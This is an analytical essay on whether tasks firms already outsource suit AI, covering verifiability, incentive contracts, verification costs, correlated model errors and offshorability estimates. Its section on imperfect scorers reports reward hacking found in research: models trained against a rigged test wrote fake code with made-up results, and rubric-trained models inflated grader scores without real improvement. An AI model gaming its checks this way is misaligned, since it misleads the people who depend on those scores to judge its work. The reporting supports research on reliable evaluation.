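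The lender can learn little about any one call by waiting to see who pays. Suppose that agents handle one call in ten badly, and that 60 percent of borrowers keep to their repayment plan after a good call and 45 percent after a bad one. Of 1,000 borrowers, 360 default after a good call and 55 after a bad one. Only 13 percent of the defaults follow a bad call, so a reviewer who listened to defaulters' calls would find bad ones just slightly more often than one who picked calls at random.

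A sample of 150 outcomes doesn't help either. On average, about 88 of the 150 borrowers would keep to their plans, compared with 90 if agents had handled every call well, and chance alone commonly changes that count by six in either direction.

The lender can also compare suppliers over a much larger number of calls. *Just Right Outsourcing* (Aron, Clemons and Reddi, 2005) recommends dividing work among several suppliers to limit opportunism. A lender that did this could assign borrowers at random to two call centres and compare repayments. If one centre mishandled 10 percent of its calls and the other 30 percent, the lender would need about 4,300 calls to each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and would have to wait six months for the results. The comparison would show which centre was better, but not which calls were mishandled.

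Ravi Aron, who did much of this research at the Wharton School, distinguishes direct errors from carry-forward errors. A direct error, such as paying an invoice twice, costs money immediately, and the firm can usually find it and measure the loss. A carry-forward error is a mistake in information that does no damage until somebody makes a decision based on it. Even then, he says, the client often can't trace the mistake to the person who made it. Aron told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that a supplier can always "point the finger back" at the client. For example, analysts in Manila whose report led a British bank to miss sales could reply that the bank's data were incomplete or its instructions ambiguous.

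Aron counts customer calls among the easier processes, because one bad call matters little and the buyer can track how many problems agents solve the first time. This works for a call about a lost card. A call to set up a repayment plan is more like the analysts' report, because the plan may fail months later and nobody can tell whether the call was to blame.

### Rules on paper and quality in numbers

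Aron and Singh sort business processes by whether the firm can codify the work, meaning write down what to do in each situation, and whether it can measure the quality of the result. The table lists their four types, with invoice entry added as an example of the first.

| Type | Can the firm write the work down? | Can it measure the quality? | Example | Risk of poor work after offshoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
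| Transparent | Yes | Yes | Invoice entry | Very low |
| Codifiable | Mostly, but only trained professionals can do it | To some extent | Accountants' and lawyers' work | Manageable if the firm can measure the end result, very high if it can't |
| Opaque | Yes | No | Underwriting insurance | Moderate |
| Noncodifiable | No | Sometimes, with difficulty | Answering suppliers' enquiries | High |

Underwriting shows that a job can be easy to document but hard to check. *Success Factors in Outsourcing Service Jobs*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, compares underwriters with heart surgeons and points out that an insurer can completely document its criteria for accepting customers. But the events people insure against may never happen, so the insurer can't easily tell whether an underwriter accepted the right customers. Because current AI depends less on written rules than the software Levy and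 Murnane described, whether a job's quality can be measured is now more useful for predicting automation than whether the job can be documented.

The borrower's call is hard to write down, like the suppliers' enquiries, and hard to measure, like underwriting. Aron and Singh describe a similar case, in which a well-known American company they call Alpha Corp. hired an Indian firm to telephone customers who seemed likely to leave and offer them fee waivers or free financial products. The agents couldn't tell what customers' reactions meant and often put customers on hold to ask Alpha's supervisors what to offer. The Indian firm kept fewer customers than Alpha had hoped, and the calls took up more and more of its managers' time.

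Aron, in *Financial Services*, gives a reason to expect this. He and his students asked executives in India, Singapore, Britain and the United States to rate 28 processes by how hard it was to deliver them reliably, at scale and to an acceptable standard. The American and Indian ratings were negatively correlated (−0.64). Executives in India and Singapore found calculation and data analysis easy, and persuasion, interpretation and judging a client's circumstances hard, while those in Britain and America said the opposite. Only one executive per country rated each process, so the individual scores are shaky, but the difference between the two groups is large.

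The statistical evidence supports the two criteria. Liu's *Offshore outsourcing of services* (2006), which drew on field research in countries including India, Mauritius and the United States, found that the quality of offshored work depended mainly on how far firms could write the process down and define quality objectively. The workers' training and experience mattered little. Liu and Aron later used the 139 processes and repeated observations of another 21, and found that output was better when processes were more codifiable and, in general, when contracts tied pay to quality. The studies cover only processes that firms had already moved offshore, so they can't show how the work that firms did not move would have fared there.

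A buyer can interpret a supplier's error rate more easily if it knows its own. CFO reports that when a software company called Business Engine began sending programming from California to Mumbai, 70 to 80 percent of the work had errors that needed fixing, compared with about 30 percent at home. Aron and Singh found that many firms don't measure quality until they outsource, so they can't tell whether the supplier is doing better or worse than their employees did.

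For the harder types of work, buyers often watch the work being done rather than rely on finished results. Ford hired the Indian company Allsec to answer suppliers' enquiries in 2003 but insisted that the agents work on Ford's premises in Chennai, under Ford managers. The investment banks that bought financial research from OfficeTiger, a supplier in the same city, worked on the same spreadsheets as its staff and could follow their progress in real time. Liu found that live monitoring by the buyer improved quality far more than the supplier's own monitoring, and that the advantage was larger for work that was harder to put into written instructions.

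The second step of the argument from outsourcing is that the firm accepts the result without watching anyone produce it. These arrangements don't fit that step, because Ford supervised the work it outsourced. An AI company that offered to take over the enquiries and send back finished answers would be asking Ford to give up the supervision that had made the outsourcing acceptable.

### Paying for what the buyer can count

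Outsourcing contracts usually include service-level targets, such as entering 98 percent of invoices correctly within two days, with penalties for missing them. Aron advises buyers to set targets for the one or two results that matter most. For a firm that handles a client's accounts, those would usually be paying and collecting bills on time and in the right amounts. He says choosing targets this way removes the uncertainty about what to measure.

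In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that workers who divide their time between several duties will neglect whatever the pay scheme leaves out. Critics of paying teachers by test results, for instance, feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and drill the skills on the test instead.

In a two-task version of their model, a worker gives attention t₁ to the first task and t₂ to the second. The buyer sees each amount with some random error and pays a fixed sum β plus α₁ per unit measured on the first task and α₂ on the second. To the worker, the deal is worth

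β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

Here C is the cost of the total effort, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two measurement errors. Effort on one task is as tiring as effort on the other, so if α₁ is higher than α₂, the worker puts all her effort into the first task. To get both done, the buyer has to pay the same rate for each. But if the second task is very hard to measure, a high rate for it makes the worker's income depend heavily on chance, and the buyer has to compensate her for the risk. It is cheaper to lower both rates. When the buyer needs both tasks and can't measure the second at all, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the buyer can measure the first perfectly. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

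Suppose each loan agent works 480 minutes a day. On a fixed wage, an agent spends twelve minutes on a call and handles 40 calls, and the resulting plans are worth $10 each to the lender, or $400 in all. If the lender pays by the call, the agent spends only eight minutes on each and handles 60, but the hurried plans are worth $5 each, or $300 in all, so the lender is worse off even though the agent handles 50% more calls.

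This helps to explain why, as Tan reported, most outsourcing companies bill for their time plus a markup. A supplier paid a fixed price for each invoice it processes gains by working faster and by cutting corners, so the buyer needs a good way to check. A supplier that charges by the hour has little reason to skimp, but also no reason to hurry. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Laffont and Tirole that similarly explains why buyers who worry about quality reimburse suppliers' costs.

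For anyone looking for tasks to give to AI, the way a firm pays for outsourced work is therefore more informative than the fact that it outsources. A wholesaler that pays per correct invoice must be able to tell when an invoice is correct, whereas a firm that pays by the hour may have no way to check the work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also implies that firms should keep hard-to-measure work in-house, where fixed wages are normal. They cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents when parts of the job were hard to measure. Outsourcing a task would be a reliable sign that its results can be checked if all firms behaved this way, but the collection calls and the work that Ford and the banks bought suggest that many don't.

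### What a signed contract proves

A contract may continue even though the buyer is unhappy with the work. Aron and Singh describe an insurance claims processor that raised its price by 65 percent at renewal. The client had disbanded its own department and had to pay for a year before it could move the work. In early 2005, both the Boston Consulting Group and Gartner predicted that half of the offshoring contracts North American companies signed between 2001 and 2004 would fall short of expectations. In a Forrester survey reported by Knowledge at Wharton, 20 percent of executives using or considering this kind of outsourcing named the lack of proper performance measures as a major challenge.

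When the buyer is content, the contract shows that its checks were good enough at that price. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier makes two more errors per hundred invoices than its own clerks did. If each error costs $10 to fix, the extra errors add $0.20 per invoice, less than the $1.20 saved on entry, so the wholesaler signs. If each costs $100, they add $2, and it keeps its clerks, even though invoice entry is just as easy to check.

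A lender that sends its calls to borrowers abroad may not know whether it is saving money. In the previous section's example, once communication costs have fallen, a twelve-minute call costs $4.32 abroad and $4.80 at home, a saving of $0.48. Suppose that a default costs the lender $2,000 and that the foreign agents mishandle one more call in every hundred than its own staff would. Since a mishandled call makes default 15 percentage points more likely, the lender loses an average of $3 a call in extra defaults to save $0.48. It would need about 1.7 million calls from each group of agents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in its repayment records, so it could renew the contract for years without finding out that it was losing money.

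## Why would AI suit the tasks that firms already buy from outside?

Before a firm can buy a task from outside, it has to turn the task into something strangers can do, and AI needs much the same preparation. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the cost of turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt the "packaging cost". It covers specifying the job, supplying the right data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. In his model, firms create tasks for AI only while the packaging costs less than the value the AI produces. A firm that outsources a task has already done much of this work, which is the best reason to expect AI to suit outsourced tasks.

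The written instructions show an AI system what the firm considers a good result. For example, the wholesaler's manual might specify that payment is due 30 days after the invoice date, not after delivery. An AI system can read the manual unchanged, but manuals written for people leave gaps that people fill by asking questions. The system would also need someone to ask, as Alpha Corp.'s agents in India did.

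When a task's inputs and outputs are digital, software can take the supplier's place without changing the work around the task. For example, a wholesaler that uses an outside supplier may already send scans and get back records.

A record of past cases lets the firm test an AI system before relying on it. After a year, the wholesaler has 16,000 scans with the entries people made from them. If AI costs $0.05 an invoice, the wholesaler can have it process all the scans again for $800 and compare the results. A new human supplier charging $1.20 an invoice would cost $19,200. Recordings of the lender's calls are less useful, because they contain only what each borrower said in reply to a particular agent. If the AI would have offered a different plan, the lender can't tell from the recording whether the borrower would have kept to it.

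If the acceptance test is automatic, it can help the model learn the task during training. Once the AI is at work, the test limits how much of its output the firm can rely on.

### Practising against a score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a program does the scoring, the model can practise without anyone checking its attempts. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues that this has changed which tasks computers take over. He says the best predictor in the 1980s was whether a programmer could specify the task, and now it is whether a program can verify the result. Karpathy later called training on automatically verifiable rewards the main new stage in building language models that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

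Karpathy says a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. Invoice entry meets all three conditions. Calls to borrowers don't meet the first, because a lender can't return a borrower to the moment before the call and try another plan.

Jason Wei, also an AI researcher, similarly argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense. The table shows how they apply to the two running examples.

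| Property | Invoice entry | Call with a borrower who can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good result is | Yes, the record matches the scan | Only for parts of the call, such as reading out the right balance |
| A check takes seconds | Yes, if a correct entry is on file | No, repayment takes months to show |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, a lender can follow thousands of loans |
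| The score closely follows quality | Yes, apart from mistakes in the file | No, borrowers often default after good calls |
| Scores can rank results | Yes, by the number of correct fields | Partly, by the amount repaid |

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. For example, an answer to a competition problem is easy to check with an answer key. A firm that outsources a task can use its archive of accepted work, which it has already paid for, as an answer key.

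Wei supports his claim by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks used to test it, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. But he adds that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore show that AI does well on checkable tasks, but are little evidence of how it does on others. Karpathy allows that a model may pick up those other tasks by imitating people or by generalising from what it has practised. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy now thinks everything can eventually be automated, that verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated, and that a model's abilities also depend on what AI companies choose to train it on.

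### What happens when the scores are wrong

Real tests make mistakes, and researchers have studied what this does to a model that trains on them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use a measure of how much a score tells the model:

J = 1 − (share of bad work that passes) − (share of good work that fails)

A perfect test has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. Suppose the wholesaler's archive is wrong for 2 percent of invoices. A correct reading then fails 2 percent of the time, and a wrong one hardly ever passes, so J is about 0.98. Under the previous section's assumptions, 45 percent of the lender's borrowers keep to their plans after a bad call and 40 percent default after a good one. Scoring the calls by repayment therefore gives a J of 1 − 0.45 − 0.40, or 0.15.

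In theory, when errors are random, a model learns at a speed proportional to J. The lender's model would then learn less than a sixth as much from each call as the wholesaler's learns from each invoice, and it would wait six months for each score. A weak signal can also make the trained model worse. In one of the surveyed experiments, models learning to write code with a J of 0.3 ended with scores between 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for a model trained on correct results.

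A little random error in checking does less harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for every attempt at a problem. With 20 percent of the results reversed, the model's final score was within one percentage point of that of a model trained on correct results, though the true loss could have been nearly three points.

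Test errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a test rigged to pass any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", a model added it to its usual working and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended up with 0.6 percent of its answers correct, compared with 85.6 percent with a test that wasn't rigged. The rigged tests' error rates at the start of training didn't predict how badly the models would turn out.

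The lender's reviewers might score calls on a list of points, such as whether the agent expressed sympathy and confirmed that the borrower understood the plan. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained on such lists for medical and scientific questions. With a weak AI grader, the models' scores rose without a matching gain when better graders scored the answers. Using a better grader reduced the problem, except when the list left out important failings. In those cases, graders that used the list preferred the trained model, while graders that judged answers as a whole preferred the model from before training. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted this problem for workers whose pay depends on only part of the job.

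Cheap AI graders can be good enough for training models. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with various AI graders. The best graders cost about $100 or more per 1,000 tasks. One that cost $0.45 led to final scores that averaged about one point below those from the best training grader. But a very weak grader left the smallest model worse than it was before training.

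Automatic training is therefore realistic for outsourced legal and financial work as well as for invoices, but a buyer's existing acceptance test may not be strong enough for it. The lender's checklist may work well enough for a few dozen human agents who mostly want to do a decent job. A model trained on the checklist makes far more attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the work is good. The risk is much smaller if the AI company trains its model on something else and the lender uses the checklist only to judge the results.

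### The cost of producing and the cost of verifying

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model the other use of checking in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of automating task i is

c_A(i) = H(i) / (K × (A + P))

Here H(i) is how much uncertainty the AI has to resolve to do the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's own data. The wholesaler's archive is part of P, so outsourcing may have lowered the cost of automating invoice entry. The cost of verifying is

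c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the verifier's wage, t(i) is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right, and S is the verifier's experience. More computing power and data keep reducing the first cost, but the second depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly.

A firm can safely automate a task if the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it, and the cost of verifying it, c_H, is below B, the most the firm will spend on verifying. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up the "runaway risk zone", where firms may use AI anyway to save money. A firm doesn't have to understand how the AI works as long as it can verify the output, just as a buyer can accept a supplier's work without watching anyone do it. Invoice entry belongs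 in the safe zone. The borrower's call belongs in the risk zone if AI can hold the conversation. A lender that buys calls it can't judge is already in a similar position with human callers.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can be zero even when nobody checks some of the work AI does. Suppose a company has ten tasks, AI can do six of them cheaply, and people can afford to verify six. The gap is zero, but if only three tasks are in both groups, the company could end up with three that AI does and nobody checks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the risk comes from the mass of such tasks.

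Verifiers can also lose their skill. In the model, experience (S) grows with practice and fades without it, so it settles at a level proportional to the amount of practice. If the wholesaler's staff cut the time they spend entering invoices from 30 hours a week to ten, S eventually falls to a third and each check takes nine minutes instead of three. The quarterly sample then costs $540 instead of $180. A firm that outsourced the task years ago may already have lost this experience, leaving it less able to supervise AI than a firm that kept its clerks.

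Taken literally, the formula for c_H overstates the wages a lender needs to spend on verifying a call. It counts the whole time that somebody is answerable for the result, which comes to six months of a reviewer's wages for one call, although a lender can wait for thousands of results at once. The delay costs the lender less in wages than in the bad calls that pile up before anyone notices, so a buyer's calculation should include those losses directly.

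### When AI is cheaper than the supplier

A buyer gains by replacing a human supplier with AI if

r + k + eL < M

where r is the cost of running the AI on one item, k is the cost of checking, e is the share of items with errors that the buyer misses, and L is the average loss from each. M is the cost of the human supplier, which also has to include the buyer's checks and the errors it misses.

The table shows this calculation with invented numbers. The wholesaler checks 150 of 4,000 invoices a quarter, and each missed error costs $10. The lender listens to one call in 50, and a badly handled call costs $300 on average, based on the previous section's figures for defaults. The table leaves out the errors that the checks catch because there are so few.

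| Cost per item | Invoice, AI | Invoice, supplier | Call, AI | Call, supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost or price | $0.05 | $1.20 | $0.50 | $4.32 |
| Checking | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Missed errors | 3% × $10 = $0.30 | 2% × $10 = $0.20 | 12% × $300 = $36.00 | 10% × $300 = $30.00 |
| Total | $0.40 | $1.45 | $36.60 | $34.42 |

The AI makes more mistakes than the supplier on both tasks. On invoices, it still cuts the cost by almost three-quarters, and the wholesaler would break even if the AI got 13.5 percent of them wrong, nearly seven times the supplier's rate. On calls, the AI costs about a ninth as much to run, but the lender still loses money. To break even, the lender would need the AI to mishandle no more than 11.3 percent of calls, compared with the supplier's 10 percent.

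The lender would struggle to tell from its repayment records which side of that line it was on, because reliably distinguishing 10 percent from 12 would take about 420,000 calls each from the AI and the supplier. Listening to every call wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would cost $4.80 a call, more than the supplier charges.

The same arithmetic can favour AI. If the AI mishandled only 9 percent of calls, its total cost would be $27.60 and the lender would save nearly $7 a call, mostly from better repayment plans. For work like this, the AI's quality matters much more to a buyer than its price.

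The calculation also weakens the case for starting with outsourced tasks. Suppose that AI, suppliers and clerks all make equally few mistakes on invoices. A firm that replaces its supplier with AI saves $1.15 an invoice, or $18,400 a year on 16,000 invoices. A firm that replaces clerks who cost $2.40 an invoice saves $37,600 a year. It may first have to spend, say, $20,000 on writing instructions and preparing tests, which the outsourcing firm has already paid for. That would leave it $17,600 in the first year, slightly less than the outsourcing firm saves, but from the second year on it would save about twice as much. It may also have to find other work for the clerks or dismiss them.

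### Copies repeat each other's mistakes

Having two people type the same data catches errors because they seldom misread the same invoice, but two copies of one AI model may well do so. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which students put each question to an AI model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, the majority answer from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time when at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed.

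GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are both wrong. Using different companies' models therefore helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

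9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same measure, human judges were worth between four and six. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even larger difference in forecasting, where the errors of three companies' models were correlated at about 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

These correlations would badly weaken double entry. The two independent typists in the previous section both got about four records in 10,000 wrong. If two AI models reading invoices have the same 2 percent error rate and their errors correlate at 0.39, both are wrong on about 80 in 10,000. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. If the invoice readers agreed that often, comparing their entries would miss about 70 of those 80 errors. They might agree less often, because there are more ways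 to misread an amount than to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly.

Having one AI check another can give a firm false confidence. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, it makes more work look verified while undetected errors grow, because the two AIs share blind spots. Planted invoices, comparisons with the original orders and a clerk's check of a random sample still work, because none of them relies on the two AIs making different mistakes.

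The similarity between copies also has an advantage. If the AI always misreads one company's invoices, the wholesaler can find the pattern once and correct it everywhere, while a human supplier would have to retrain each typist. But an update to the model can introduce a new error into every invoice overnight, so the wholesaler would need to check a new sample of invoices after each update, whereas a quarterly sample might be enough with a human supplier.

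Dividing work among suppliers also protects a buyer less when the suppliers sell AI, because two start-ups with separate contracts and prices may run on the same underlying model. A lender that hires both, or replaces one with the other, may get the same bad repayment plans from each.

### Who answers for a mistake

A buyer can withhold payment from a human supplier, sue it or move the work elsewhere. Nobody can sue an AI model, so the buyer needs a company that will accept responsibility for what the model does. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by selling guaranteed results. To offer guarantees, a company would need enough capital to pay for failures and good enough data to verify results at low cost. Without such guarantees or strict liability, a firm may rationally use AI it can't verify because other people bear part of the harm. For example, the lender's $300 doesn't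 include the harm a default does to the borrower.

Garicano's autonomy threshold, the point at which AI can do a task alone, depends on responsibility as well as ability. His example is radiologists, who remain in demand although AI beat them on some benchmarks as early as 2017. Liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved in every scan. In his model, when computing power is plentiful and AI can work alone, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. If every result still needs a person, everyone stays employed and wages move closer together. A law that required a person to approve every repayment plan would keep the lender's calls below the threshold however good the AI became.

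According to Markus' Academy, Garicano gives another reason to keep a person involved, which is that people judge the process when they can't judge the outcome. A borrower can't tell whether she got the best available plan, but she can tell whether anyone listened to her. The outsourced call meets this need to be heard only to the extent that the agent has some freedom to respond, and a tightly scripted call may not meet it any better than a machine would.

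AI can also make the existing human supplier harder to hold to account. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In their model, a worker who cuts corners still produces a good result with probability q. She gets paid only for good results, so the payment that makes care worthwhile is at least

(cost of careful work − cost of careless work) / (1 − q)

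Suppose a worker is paid only for batches that turn out well. Careful work always turns out well, and careless work does 80 percent of the time. If she values the effort of doing a batch carefully at $6 and carelessly at $4, she needs at least $10 a batch to take care. If AI reduces those figures to $5 and $1, she needs at least $20, even though both ways of working have become easier. A payment scheme that used to get good work out of a supplier may therefore stop working once the supplier's staff use AI.

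### Which conditions carry over

| What outsourcing relies on | Does AI need it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work that arrives and leaves as files | As much | Software has to be able to receive the work |
| Written instructions | As much | AI can learn a procedure from examples, but the firm still has to say what it wants |
| A record of past cases | More | People can learn by asking, while AI developers need cases for tests and training |
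| A reliable check on results | More | Copies repeat mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit a weak test |
| Someone who pays for mistakes | More | The AI itself can't be liable, and a new supplier may use the same model |
| Working hours that overlap | No | Software can run at any hour |
| Low wages abroad | No | AI's running cost doesn't depend on where the buyer is |
| Enough work to occupy a team | No | The same model can serve many small buyers |

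Many tasks have stayed in-house because outsourcing requires conditions that AI doesn't. A shop with 50 invoices a week would save $3,120 a year by sending them to a supplier abroad at half the cost of its own clerk. If finding the supplier, negotiating a contract and training its staff cost $5,000, the owner wouldn't recover the money until the second year and may well not bother. An AI service at $0.05 an invoice would save her about $6,100 a year, and if it already handled ordinary invoices for other shops, she would need little more than a scanner. The shop's invoices suit AI as well as the wholesaler's do, even though the shop has never outsourced anything.

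## Which jobs did economists judge offshorable, and are they the ones exposed to AI?

If a shop has never sent its invoices abroad, economists have no contract to study, even if someone abroad could process them well. In the 2000s, several economists therefore estimated which American jobs could move abroad, whether or not any had. Their rankings cover most of the workforce, so researchers can compare them with estimates of which jobs AI could affect. But the economists disagreed widely about which jobs were offshorable, and some of the reasons they disagreed matter for AI too.

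### Blinder's three questions

The best-known ranking is in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007) by Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist. He and a research assistant went through O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what people in each occupation do. They divided a few mixed occupations into parts, for a total of 817. For instance, they split customer service representatives into four equal groups, because some work entirely by telephone and others spend their time visiting customers.

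They then put up to three yes-or-no questions to each occupation.

1. Does the worker need to be close to a particular place in the United States? If so, as with a taxi driver or a child-care worker, the job can't move.
2. If not, does the worker need to be close to the rest of the work unit? A proofreader doesn't, so the job is highly offshorable.
3. If so, does the whole unit need to be in the United States? A factory worker has to be in the factory, but the factory can be in China. An oil-field crew has to be where the oil is.

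| Category | Occupations | Workers in 2004 | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 59 | 8.2 million | 76–100 | Computer programmers (100), data-entry clerks (100), bookkeeping clerks (84) |
| Offshorable | 151 | 20.7 million | 51–75 | Software engineers (74), bill collectors (65) |
| Hard to offshore | 74 | 8.8 million | 26–50 | Travel agents (50), sales managers (26) |
| Non-offshorable | 533 | 92.6 million | 0–25 | Doctors, taxi drivers, child-care workers |

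Within a category, Blinder set the score by judgement, giving lower scores to jobs that depend on personal contact. O*NET rates the importance of working directly with the public at 28 out of 100 for financial analysts and 74 for sales managers. Partly for this reason, he gave the analysts 76 and the sales managers 26. The scores only rank occupations, so medical transcription's 95 and data entry's 100 don't mean that transcription is 5 percent less offshorable.

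Blinder's estimate of the share of American jobs that were offshorable depended on the cutoff score he used. A cutoff of 51 gave 22.2 percent, 37 gave 25.6 percent, and 26 gave 29.0 percent, or 37.8 million jobs. He was looking a decade or two ahead and assumed that communications would improve without any dramatic breakthrough. He was counting jobs that could move, not predicting that they would. The title of *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023), from the Washington think tank EIG, reflects a later view that people had worried too much.

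Blinder's test was whether a worker could deliver the service from far away with little or no loss of quality, but he didn't ask whether the buyer could tell if quality had fallen. He gave insurance underwriters an offshorability score of 85, bookkeeping clerks 84 and bill collectors 65, although a buyer can check bookkeeping far more easily than underwriting or calls to borrowers.

Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics came slightly closer to measuring how easily work can be checked. In *Service-providing occupations, offshoring, and the labor market*, Moncarz, Wolf and Wright (2008) scored 160 service occupations on four questions worth up to four points each. They asked how easily the work's inputs and outputs travel, how little the worker deals with other types of workers, how little local or cultural knowledge the job needs, and how far the work can follow a script. They included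 the last question partly because a company can more easily tell whether scripted work is getting done.

Work can get done without being done well, though. On the economists' scale, underwriters and bill collectors scored 14 out of 16, one point above bookkeeping clerks.

The Bureau's question about other workers roughly measures how much coordination a job requires, and it can completely change an occupation's ranking. Computer systems analysts scored 93 out of 100 with Blinder but 6 out of 16 at the Bureau, presumably because they spend much of their time finding out what other departments need. They can do that by telephone from abroad, which is enough for Blinder's test, but explaining those needs still takes time. The Bureau's low score is probably the more useful guide for someone deciding what to hand to an AI system.

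### Counting jobs in other ways

Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll had taken a more cautious approach in 2003, including only occupations in which firms had already offshored some work or were planning to. Moncarz and colleagues report that this gave 49 occupations with 14 million jobs, or 11 percent of employment in 2001. Because the method relies on firms' actions and plans, it is closer than Blinder's to the evidence from signed contracts. But it counts every job in an occupation even if firms had moved only a few of them, and it leaves out work that nobody had yet thought of moving.

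Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer instead identified tradable occupations by how geographically concentrated they were. An occupation can cluster in a few places, as film-making does, if people in one city can serve customers in another. Otherwise it has to spread out with the population, as hairdressing does. In 2006 Jensen and Kletzer estimated that 38 percent of American workers were in tradable occupations. Published estimates then ranged from 11 to 38 percent, a range Blinder called distressingly wide.

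The methods' ratings differ even more for particular jobs. Kletzer also published ratings for individual occupations, and Blinder used some of them to argue that a mechanical method can go badly wrong.

| Method | Data-entry clerks | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Blinder's judgement | 100 out of 100 | 51 for half of them, 25 or below for the rest |
| Kletzer's geographic method | 7% tradable | 96% tradable |
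| Bureau of Labor Statistics questions | 16 out of 16 | 10 out of 16 |

Blinder called ratings like these "plainly wrong", and for offshoring he has a point, since a lawyer in Mumbai can't argue a case in an Ohio court. The geographic ratings make more sense as a record of how American firms had arranged their work. Companies all over the country already hired law firms in New York or Washington, whereas in 2000 most businesses probably had someone nearby typing in their data, even though they could have bought that work at a distance. In the argument from outsourcing to AI, work that firms already buy at a distance counts as stronger evidence than work they only could buy that way. Here, that reasoning would have pointed to lawyers long before data-entry clerks.

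To check his own judgement of which jobs were offshorable, Blinder first built a mechanical ranking from five O*NET ratings of personal contact, such as selling to others or caring for them. Its rank correlation with his own ranking was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. The mechanical ranking put telemarketers 208th out of 259 for offshorability, while Blinder had put them eighth. They ranked so low presumably because selling is most of their job and O*NET's rating covers selling by telephone as well as in person.

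He then hired a human resources professional to rank the occupations without seeing his scores. The two agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 percent. If each had said yes just as often but at random, they would have agreed about 52 percent of the time. Among the 202 occupations that both thought offshorable, the correlation between their rankings was 0.38.

The published version, Blinder's *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (2009), reports the largest check of his scores. Harvard Business School staff had 901 MBA students rate the occupations in teams. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's, and the students judged between 21 and 42 percent of jobs offshorable. So people who rate occupations independently produce broadly similar lists, but an occupation's exact position on any one list isn't very reliable.

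### Asking workers about their own jobs

A single score for an occupation also hides differences between people with the same job title, so Blinder and Krueger asked workers directly. In June and July 2008 a survey company telephoned households at random and interviewed 2,513 people in the labour force. The response rate was only 17.9 percent, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match the population.

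They measured offshorability in three main ways.

| Measure | How it worked | Share of jobs offshorable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own classification | Workers said whether they could do their job from a remote location | 25.3% |
| Inferred from answers | Workers said how much face-to-face contact they had, whether they could deliver the work from elsewhere, and how much quality would suffer | 27.5% |
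| Professional coders | Coders rated each worker's description of the job on a five-point scale | 22–23% |

The averages come to about 25 percent, close to Blinder's middle estimate. Pairs of measures agreed on between 70 and 79 percent of individual jobs, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most jobs are clearly not offshorable. The coders' classification and the workers' own agreed on 70.2 percent of jobs, while two unrelated measures with the same overall shares would have agreed on about 64 percent. Only 8.1 percent of jobs were offshorable under both classifications, and 29.8 percent were offshorable under just one. The survey is good evidence that about a quarter of American jobs were offshorable, but much weaker evidence about which jobs they were.

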